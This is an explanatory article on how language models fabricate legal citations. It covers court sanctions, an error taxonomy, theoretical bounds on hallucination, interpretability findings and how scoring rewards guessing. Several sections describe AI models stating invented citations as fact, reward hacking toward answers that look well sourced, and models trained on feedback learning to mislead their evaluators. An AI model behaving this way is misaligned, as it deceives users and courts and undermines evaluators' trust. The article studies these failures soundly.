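# Language model confabulation, from early chatbot errors to court sanctions over fabricated citations

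## What confabulation is and why a false citation matters in court

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state false things as fact without basis. Researchers call this confabulation or, more often, hallucination. These false statements include references to court decisions, some of which have reached judges in signed court papers. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) give an example from an experiment in which they had ChatGPT models draft legal documents: "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The form is correct down to the punctuation, but the case at page 348 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter, second series, is Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co., and pages 352 and 353 do not discuss grand jury subpoenas.

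### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Given the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) and so on, where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. After "995 F.2d" the most likely continuation is a number, so the model supplies one, but prediction alone does not include looking up which case appears at that citation.

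Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model. The model starts with random internal settings and works through a very large body of text, predicting each token from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the settings to raise the probability the model gives to the tokens that actually came next. Grammar, style and factual knowledge all improve prediction, so the model picks up a good deal of each. If the text includes court opinions, the model learns what citations look like and also learns some real ones.

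A pretrained model continues text, so when given a question, it may well write a second question instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers tune the model on examples of good answers, then on the judgments of people who compare pairs of answers, or on rewards from automatic checks such as whether a piece of code runs. The model still writes one token at a time, but post-training changes which continuations are likely, and therefore how often the model abstains (declines to answer or says that it does not know).

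### Two words from psychiatry

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus. Computer scientists first borrowed the word for a useful technique called "face hallucination", which sharpened a blurred portrait by adding plausible detail. In a 2015 blog post, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used it to describe a small language model writing an incorrect citation link, so the word has applied to false references for about as long as it has applied to language models. Newspapers began using it this way after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

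The term "confabulation" comes from the study of memory. Patients with certain brain injuries or dementias fill a gap in memory with something false, believe it, and confidently stand by it when others object. A questioner can also prompt this behaviour by asking for something the person does not know. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) used this method to collect false answers from people. An answer about the contribution rules for a Roth IRA, an American retirement account, included a made-up flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory payouts from the age of 65, yet all its terms were ones used in financial regulation. A fabricated citation likewise presents false content in the correct register.

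Some writers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because they think the latter implies too much. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) reports Smith and colleagues' argument that anyone who says a model hallucinates must also believe that it perceives. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the newer term is more considerate towards people with mental illness and better conveys the absence of malice. It also concedes that both terms liken a program to a psychiatric patient, and that technical writers commonly use them interchangeably. "Confabulation" seems to fit false citations better, since the failure is more like faulty recall than faulty sight.

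A few researchers define confabulation more narrowly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts an error as confabulation only if it persists whatever one changes at the time of answering. It contrasts this with "semantic illusion", in which the relevant knowledge is present but unused, as when people who know the story of Noah answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. The distinction matters to an engineer looking for a remedy, but a judge faces the same false citation either way. The broader sense, false content that a model presents as fact without a basis, is the one that fits the court cases.

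Confabulation in this sense differs from lying. A liar asserts something he believes is false so that someone else will believe it. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) borrows the phrase "honest lying" from the psychiatric literature, where it describes confabulation in humans. The paper suggests that a model "may honestly believe" in a section of examples that its instructions mention but do not contain. The behaviour does not prove this, since whether models believe anything is disputed. To distinguish confabulation from lying, it is enough that a model can produce a false citation without aiming to deceive.

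Confabulation also differs from repeating a popular misconception. Many people wrongly think that an undercover police officer must admit to being one if asked. A model that makes this claim is repeating something people have said and written, whereas a fabricated citation usually has no such origin.

An outdated answer also has a basis, but one that is out of date. A model whose training text ends before June 2022 will answer that Roe v. Wade protects a constitutional right to abortion, which was true until the Supreme Court overruled that decision. However, the distinction between outdated answers and confabulation is not sharp. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* names the lack of current information after a training cut-off as a cause of confabulation, and a model asked about last month's ruling may invent one instead of giving an old answer.

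### The parts of a case citation

American courts decide questions of law by following precedent, which means earlier decisions on the same question. A higher court's decisions bind the courts below it, and decisions from elsewhere may persuade. Much of a legal brief therefore consists of claims about what other courts have held, and readers use the citations to check them. Lawyers write citations in a standard form from a manual called the Bluebook. Liu and colleagues give this example: "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)".

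| Part | In the example | Why a court depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Party names | Aves v. Shah | They identify the dispute and offer a second way to find the decision if a number is wrong |
| Volume | 997 | It narrows the search to one book in a long series |
| Reporter | F.2d | It names the series, here the Federal Reporter, second series |
| First page | 762 | Together with volume and reporter, it fixes where the decision begins |
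| Court | 10th Cir. | It shows whether the decision binds: rulings of the Tenth Circuit bind federal trial courts in Kansas but not in New York |
| Year | 1993 | It tells the reader which later rulings or statutes may have changed the law |
| Page of the passage | 767 | It leads to the words that are supposed to support the argument |

Lawyers call the last item a pincite. The Bluebook makes it optional, but judges care about it because an opinion may run to dozens of pages. In 2024 a federal court in Ohio warned that it would "disregard citations to caselaw that are not supported by pinpoint citations". Many decisions never appear in a printed reporter, so lawyers cite them by a database number such as "2019 WL 1396975". "WL" stands for Westlaw, a commercial service, and someone without a subscription may have no easy way to look the number up.

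The parts of a citation overlap, so a reader who notices an ordinary human mistake in one part can use the others to find the right decision. While testing software that checks citations, Liu and colleagues came across more than ten typing errors in briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022. One brief gave "216 F.3d 659" for 276 F.3d 659, and another had "Plyer v. Doe" for Plyler v. Doe. A fabricated citation has no decision to find, and a reader may have to search for a long time to be sure of that. Fabricated citations appeared before language models (a federal court in Puerto Rico dealt with one in 2009), but they were rare.

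A false citation harms many people besides the person who filed it. Judge Castel (2023) described these harms in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, the New York ruling that fined two lawyers and their firm over fake cases from ChatGPT. The opponent spends time and money exposing the deception, and the court loses time it needs for other cases. The client may go without arguments that real precedents would have supported. Judges find their names on opinions they never wrote. Castel also warned that a future litigant might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt that it exists.

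### Five kinds of citation error

From filings that courts had already questioned, Liu and colleagues drew up a classification with five categories.

The plainest kind of false citation is to a case that does not exist. In a Nevada lawsuit, Sims v. Souily-Lefave, a self-represented litigant ("pro se" in American usage) cited a non-existent decision, "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)".

A citation has a mismatched case name when the name belongs to one case and the reference number to another. A plaintiff's lawyer in Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., Inc." as a Pennsylvania appeal decision of 27 March 2019, with the number 2019 WL 1396975. Westlaw uses that number for Dolberry v. Jakob, which a federal court in northern New York decided on 28 March 2019. The grand jury citation at the start is also a mismatch. These first two categories overlap, since a model can attach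 an invented name to a real reference. One of the fake opinions in Castel's case relied on "Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.", a decision that does not exist, and gave a page reference where the reporter prints Gibbs v. Maxwell House.

A citation with the wrong page number sends the reader to the right case but the wrong place in it. Liu and colleagues made their own example of this category by changing "830 F.3d at 514" to "830 F.3d at 511".

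Misquotation credits an opinion with words it does not contain. The plaintiff in Harris v. Take-Two Interactive attributed a passage on the power of judges "to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct" to the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in Chambers v. NASCO, but the passage is not in the decision. Chambers does concern a court's inherent power to punish bad faith, so the quotation sounds plausible.

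In the last category, misrepresented content, the case is real but does not support the point it is cited for. In the defamation suit Jakes v. Youngblood, a defence lawyer cited Blackwell v. Eskin for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of the defamatory words. Blackwell contains nothing about identifying a speaker's defamatory words in a complaint.

The first two categories are fabricated citations in the strict sense. They are also the easiest to notice with a good legal database, because looking up the reference returns either nothing or a case with the wrong name. A failed search in a free archive is a reason for suspicion but not proof. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from appeal briefs that predate ChatGPT, and 2,854 of them, about one in ten, were missing from CourtListener, the main free collection of American opinions.

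Looking up the case won't reveal the other three categories of error, because the case exists and its name is right. Someone has to open the opinion and compare it with the citation to catch a wrong page or an altered quotation, and has to understand the opinion to catch misrepresented content. Liu and colleagues consider misrepresented content the error most likely to distort the outcome of a case.

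In one test, software detected some kinds of citation error more reliably than others. A checking program built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with access to CourtListener and web search, found all the non-existent and mismatched citations, 95% of the misquotations and 83% of the misrepresentations, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. A second program, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, found about two thirds of the misrepresentations and almost none of the wrong page numbers. The test did not measure how well people detect these errors.

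These figures need some care because the researchers planted most of the errors themselves. The result on page numbers was poor partly because free copies of opinions often lack the printed pagination. Misquotations may well be harder for people to catch than for software. The planted ones changed a word or two without changing the sense ("falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions"). A search for the exact words finds such changes at once, but a tired reader can easily miss them. About six in ten of the passages the GPT-5 program flagged were in fact sound.

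### The duty of the person who signs

A lawyer who signs a federal court filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that they have made an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances and that the filing's legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Castel wrote that lawyers may use reliable AI tools but remain responsible for ensuring that their filings are accurate.

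A litigant who signs without a lawyer gives the same certification. The duty to check therefore existed before anyone put a chatbot's answer into a brief, and researchers had described language models' tendency to confabulate in print by 2020. The 2023 sanctions in Mata v. Avianca drew wide attention, but Liu and colleagues have since identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is still growing.

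## How a model writes a citation to a case that does not exist

A language model writes a false citation the same way it writes a true one, by adding one likely token after another. It learns the format from every citation in its pretraining text, but it can learn a particular case's volume and page only from text that cites that case. Where such text is scarce, the model still writes a volume and page number in the right format.

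### Filling in one citation

One example is the grand jury citation that Liu and colleagues obtained from ChatGPT, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The following explanation is a reconstruction based on how language models generate text, not a record of what ChatGPT calculated.

In a legal draft, a case name often follows a statement of law. Many proceedings without two opposing parties have names that begin with "In re" ("in the matter of"), and a number of real decisions about grand juries have names close to this one. A model is therefore likely to write this name next, although the name does little to identify a particular decision.

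The model writes a volume number next. If the training text had repeated one citation after this case name many times, its volume number would have most of the probability. Otherwise the probability spreads over many numbers, and the software still picks one. Once "995" is in the text, it limits what can follow. The Supreme Court's official reports have not reached volume 995, but the second series of the Federal Reporter runs to volume 999, so "F.2d" fits.

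The page number is the hardest part of a case citation for a model to get right. A volume of the Federal Reporter has more than a thousand pages, and no rule connects the subject of a case with the page it starts on, so a model that has not stored the reference can only guess.

The remaining parts of the citation are easier to produce. A pincite is usually a few pages after the first page, and Bluebook style shortens the second number of a range, so "352–53" fits the pattern. A draft for a federal court in New York will mostly cite the Second Circuit. Volumes numbered in the high 990s date from 1993 (Aves v. Shah, at 997 F.2d 762, is another example), so a model can match the year to the volume without any information about the case.

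Each part of the made-up citation is likely given the parts before it, but the full citation doesn't match any real decision. Readers can't tell from the finished text which numbers the model gave a high probability and which it picked from many plausible alternatives.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show the same thing with a simpler fact, Adam Kalai's birthday. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month, but only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three have the right format but are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. When they asked ChatGPT for the title of his doctoral dissertation, it gave the right university, a year that was off by one and a false title on roughly the right subject.

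In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about federal case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, with the software set to take the most likely token every time. The models still fabricated thousands of citations, so random token selection is not the main problem. When a model assigns about the same probability to a thousand page numbers, even the most likely one is almost certainly wrong.

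### Why good prediction produces false statements

Some researchers attribute confabulation to writing one token at a time, because a model can produce an opening that it cannot complete truthfully. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) accept that this may affect current models, whose computing power is limited, but deny that it is a statistical cause. A document's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training on the next token and training on whole documents have the same objective. Kalai and Vempala argue instead that a model that predicts text well will state some falsehoods, even if its training text contains none.

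The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. Anyone who knows arithmetic can confirm that 17 is less than 252,395 without having seen the statement before, but nobody can work out what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday from what other people ate. The volume and page numbers of a court decision are mostly arbitrary in this sense.

Kalai and Vempala call a plausible statement of this kind a "factoid", whether it is true or false, and make four assumptions:

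- Each training document contains at most one factoid.
- The training text contains only true ones.
- Many more factoids are false than true.
- After training, all the factoids that the training text left out are equally likely to be true. (A weaker version of the result allows limited differences.)

They also assume that the documents are independent draws from an unchanging source and that the model writes without a prompt.

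The result depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if all the factoids it produces with a given probability have, on average, that same probability of appearing in real text.

The last ingredient is Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose someone draws 100 citations at random from a law library, and 30 of them are to cases that appear only once in the sample. Turing's method then puts the chance that the next citation is to a case not already in the sample at about 30%.

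In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text estimates how often real text states a fact that the training text left out. A calibrated model must give unseen factoids, taken together, about that much probability. It cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99% over the possible training sets,

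hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model, of no practical use, whose hallucination rate is at most M, so the bound cannot be made much stronger in general.

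*Innovation* (2026) explains that, in this framework, a statement is a fact if and only if it belongs to the source of the training documents. Even a real ruling would count as a hallucination if no document in the source mentioned it.

### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to all kinds of errors. They showed that writing valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a given text is valid, a task they call the "Is-It-Valid" problem.

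The test uses a mixed pile of statements. Half come from valid training text and half are random picks from the set of possible errors. The language model serves as the judge: a statement counts as valid if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If m is the share of the pile that this judge gets wrong, and err is the probability that the model's own writing is an error, then

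err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to them.

Each half of the pile counts equally, so 2m is the fraction of errors above the threshold plus the fraction of valid text below it.

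Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|. If a tenth of all possible errors are above it, the model writes those errors at least a tenth of the time.

If a fifth of the valid text is below the threshold, the model must, to within δ, assign a fifth of its probability to statements below it. Each valid statement there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they take up at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and the rest goes to errors. Adding the two amounts gives the bound.

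If a model cannot tell real references from invented ones at all, m is close to one half and the bound is close to 1, so nearly every reference it writes is false.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor would improve the model's predictions, further training will usually make that change. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training, which fits this account.

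### A worked example with rarely cited cases

From this reduction Kalai and colleagues derive a new version of the bound for arbitrary facts, with prompts and with "I don't know" as a permitted answer. Each prompt has one correct answer, picked uniformly at random and independently of the other prompts. The training text gives either that answer or "I don't know". A prompt is a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, and the singleton rate s is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method then produces a model for which

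err ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Suppose the prompt is the name of a court case and the answer is its volume and page. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. They assume two separate training sets, one of rarely cited cases and one of much-cited cases, each with ten million examples and no "I don't know" answers. A model might use the year to narrow the choice to a few dozen volumes, which would still leave about 50,000 wrong combinations of volume and page.

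| | Rarely cited cases | Much-cited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples (N) | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Cases that appear exactly once | 4,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Singleton rate (s) | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 2/W | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Miscalibration (δ), assumed | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Lower bound on the error rate | 0.34 | none (the sum is negative) |

With these figures, a pretrained model would give a false reference for at least 34% of the rarely cited cases. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated model can keep its error rate close to s, about 40% here. The theorem does not imply that a model must make errors on much-cited cases.

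The errors come from cases that the training text never mentions. The four million singletons indicate how many such cases there are, but the model need not get the singletons themselves wrong, since it could memorise every one.

### What the bound does not show

Real case citations are probably not singletons as often as in the first column. Kalai and Vempala expect references to books and articles to appear more than once in the training text, because authors list their work on CVs and indexes copy the entries. They conclude that it is not statistically inevitable for a model to invent such references. The same may hold for many court decisions, which appear in databases and in later opinions.

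They suggest limited capacity as another possible cause. A model may have far more internal settings than there are articles in the world, but those settings also have to store everything else it has learned.

The same reduction implies that if a type of model would misjudge many statements even with its best possible settings, it must also write many errors, however often the facts appear in training. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an old type of model that predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model cannot reliably complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because the "She" or "He" that decides between "her mind" and "his mind" is too far back. Its error rate on the pair is at least one half. Nobody has shown that modern models fail on case citations for a comparable reason.

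Naboulsi's results also suggest that rarity does not fully explain fabrication. His legal questions covered both well-known appellate decisions and federal district court opinions cited in 2 to 49 later documents. Across all three subjects, post-training raised fabrication at least as steeply for well-known works as for obscure ones.

In "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" (2023), Kalai and Vempala reject the view that hallucination is inevitable, although the word "must" in the title has encouraged it. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to that view. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what they cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text.

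The bound therefore applies to pretrained models that imitate their training text. Such a model abstains only about as often as people do in that text, and lawyers rarely write in a published brief that they have forgotten a citation. Post-training can make a model abstain more often, so that the bound no longer applies. Whether it does depends partly on how developers score answers, since common tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

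Kalai and Vempala note that their form of calibration is often impractical to measure, and that documents with several related facts might lead to fewer hallucinations than their model predicts. Kalai and colleagues count a response as one error whether it contains one falsehood or ten, a crude measure for a brief with a dozen citations. On the other hand, both papers assume training text without mistakes, but real training text has many.

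### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

To decline to answer, a model also needs an internal signal that separates names it has facts about from names it does not. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found such signals in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024).

A model internally represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this list down into a few "directions" from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone.

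"Do I Know This Entity?" tested Gemma models on the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The paper left out the names in between and looked for directions in the models' internal activations that were active for one group but not the other. The directions that best separated the two groups did so for all four kinds of name. One "unknown" direction was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the song "Turquoise Submarine".

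Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these directions while the smaller Gemma chat model answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the unknown direction, the model declined almost every time. When they prevented the model from using that direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer to a question it had previously declined, about a non-existent player named Wilson Brown. The directions came from the pretrained model and still worked in the chat version, so post-training probably repurposed an existing signal.

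The signals also affect how the model retrieves facts. Parts of the network called attention heads carry information from a name to the place where the answer begins. Several of them attended less to unknown names, and adding the direction for unknown names weakened their attention to known names too.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and described it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable copy of parts of the model from 30 million "features", units that often stand for a recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then tested the result by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

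The model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball" when the prompt was not formatted as a conversation. In a conversation, it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. Tracing the model's internal features suggested that "can't answer" features are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers. When researchers strengthened the "known entity" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a sport apparently at random, in some cases chess.

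This mechanism can misfire and produce a false citation. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the computer scientist whose 2015 blog post applied "hallucination" to a false link. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. His name had weakly activated some known-entity features, although the model did not have the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who was one of the study's authors.

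False case citations may arise in a similar way. "Second Circuit" and "grand jury subpoenas" are familiar phrases in legal text and could suppress a refusal even if the model has not stored a suitable decision. Neither team tested this on court cases.

The evidence from inside the models has other limits. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes. Some interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was apparently not enough to make the model decline the Michael Jordan question. Ferrando and colleagues also saw weaker effects in the larger Gemma model.

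### Reading the signal while the model writes

A familiar name does not guarantee a correct answer, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal of uncertainty about the answer itself. In a small Gemma chat model, they found a direction that predicted whether the model would answer correctly, with a score of 0.73. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random error as more likely to be wrong than a random correct answer. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

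Naboulsi applied a similar test to citations. He took 4,587 citations, 2,363 fabricated and 2,224 real, from the answers of Tülu-3-8B, a small open model. He then trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish the two using the model's internal state as it processed each citation. The classifier scored 0.886 on citations from questions not used in training. Question difficulty did not explain the result, because a classifier based on a rough measure of difficulty scored only 0.522.

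A second classifier, trained on general true and false statements, scored 0.947 on similar statements but did no better than chance on the citations. A general truth detector may therefore miss false citations, and a useful one may have to be trained on citations directly. Naboulsi rejects the conclusion that the model "knows" when a citation is false, since a classifier can find a pattern that the model does not use. He also worked alone and tested only a compressed copy of one small model, because he lacked the computing power for the larger one he had planned to test. The score on citations covers legal, scientific and medical citations together.

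Other results from the same study suggest that asking for sources can itself lead models to fabricate them. When Naboulsi asked post-trained models for at least two citations, the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources produced a much smaller increase. Three of the four pretrained models he tested fabricated less when asked for citations, partly because they seldom supplied any. Naboulsi concedes that the post-trained models may simply have been following the instruction to cite.

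## Why training and grading leave models guessing

Some models have internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, which developers could build on to make a model decline questions it cannot answer. But common ways of testing and training models encourage guessing. On most tests, a guess has some chance of earning credit while "I don't know" earns none, and people who rate answers may reward citations without looking them up.

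### What a guess is worth

Suppose a test asks for the volume and page of a court decision, and a model's best candidate has a 10% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Even a guess with a one-in-a-million chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

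"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two imaginary models. Model A answers when it knows and says so when it does not. Model B does the same, except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. B makes more false statements than A but scores higher on tests that give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know."

Particle.news, in *OpenAI Says Incentives Drive AI Hallucinations, Calls for Scoreboard Overhaul*, reports OpenAI's figures for two of its models on one test. A GPT-5 model declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. The GPT-5 model therefore got 22% right and o4-mini got 24% right, so a ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

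Test scores can influence training because developers may use them to choose between versions of a model, and because some tests double as training material. In reinforcement learning, a program or a person scores the model's answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When GSM8K supplies the reward, a reply without the right number scores zero, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

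### Charging for wrong answers

A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice. If the people running a test want answers only when the model is more than 75% confident, they can deduct 3 points for a wrong answer and keep abstention at 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points on average. At exactly 75% confidence, answering and abstaining have the same average score.

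For any threshold t, the penalty that has this effect is t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t.

| Threshold (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score at 10% confidence | At 60% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong scoring) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
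| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8 | −3 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Some exams for people already deduct marks for wrong answers, including India's JEE, an engineering entrance exam, and formerly the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same when testing language models. One condition is that each question's instructions state the confidence threshold and the penalty. If the threshold is hidden, a model that often declines to answer scores best under some penalties and a model that guesses more scores best under others, so developers have no agreed target. With a stated threshold, a single model could be best at every setting, and testers could check whether it answers fewer questions, and more accurately, as the threshold rises.

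The second condition is that the change reaches the tests developers already compete on. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scored answers on a scale but might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. They argue that a separate hallucination test cannot outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

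*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature in April 2026, presents a revised version of the argument. According to Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), this version gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p points on average, so the rule is still to answer when p exceeds t.

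### How far the reform has spread

By late 2026 some new benchmarks penalised wrong answers, but well-known older ones still did not. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge that cites Kalai and colleagues, subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and counts abstentions as 0. This scoring matches the t = 0.5 row of the table. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points for an error, which sets the threshold at 80%. It tests commercial products that answer from a set of documents, but does not tell them the penalty or the threshold.

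Both add new tests, and Kalai and colleagues considered adding tests insufficient. In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* found that MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, four tests it describes as dominating the leaderboards, still gave no credit for abstaining.

It is unclear whether any laboratory has adopted stated thresholds in its own training or release tests. OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, promoted the argument in a September 2025 post on its website by Kalai and colleagues. The post says GPT-5 has significantly fewer hallucinations, but a lower rate does not show how the company scored the model during training.

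### Telling a model the rule

A stated threshold helps only if models act on it. In the Nature article's case study, four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a program that declined every question would have.

Moon looked for the reason in twelve versions of small open models and found that they responded to how the prompt worded the option to abstain, but barely to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

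Moon then told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be correct, so they didn't have to estimate this themselves and only had to compare the figure with the threshold. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters (internal settings), so the result may not carry over to the much larger ones behind commercial chatbots.

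Other experiments with instructions suggest something similar. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models the penalty for an error and left them to work out how confident they should be before answering. According to Moon's summary, they abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the penalty, yet their scores improved when the researchers later applied a cut-off to their stated confidence. The stated confidence was therefore informative, but the models' decisions did not reflect it. *I-CALM* (2026), which also uses only prompting, got a stronger response by rewarding abstention than by raising the penalty for errors.

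### Rewarding answers that look sourced

Human preference is another source of reward. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers human raters will prefer, then tune the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Raters who don't check citations reward invented ones as much as real ones. For example, a user might ask a model for authority on disclosing grand jury material. In one possible answer, the model says it can't identify a suitable case. In another, it states a rule and gives two perfectly formatted citations. A rater who looks up the citations will reject the second answer if they are fake. But a rater with a few minutes and no legal database will probably prefer it, and tuning will then make similar answers more likely.

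Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the stand-in is an answer that looks sourced. Naboulsi tested whether fabricated citations fit this description. He cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, who found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators even though no one trained them to.

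Naboulsi built a scorer to stand in for a careless rater. It uses only surface features of an answer: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author and journal names look. Naboulsi trained it on answers from one family of models and then used it to score answers from another. It scored the post-trained model's answer higher than the pretrained model's in 86% of pairs.

The preference came almost entirely from the number of citations. Among the 904 pairs with equal numbers, the rate fell to 52%, and all but 48 were ties. A reward for quantity alone would favour the models that fabricate more. The experiment does not show whether human raters, or the reward models that laboratories use, also favour a higher number of citations.

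### Naboulsi's experiment

Naboulsi registered his hypotheses and analysis methods before querying any model. His 900 questions are split equally among law, science and medicine. In each subject, 100 questions concern well-known works, 100 concern real but rarely cited works, and 100 ask about something that does not exist, so they have no correct citation.

The twelve model versions came from three families: Tülu 3 in two sizes, both built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2. Each family supplied a pretrained model, one tuned on example answers, one further tuned on preferences, and the final release. Every version answered every question under four prompts, producing 43,200 answers. The first prompt was the question alone, the second asked for at least two citations, the third stated that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and the fourth asked for a long answer and did not mention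 sources.

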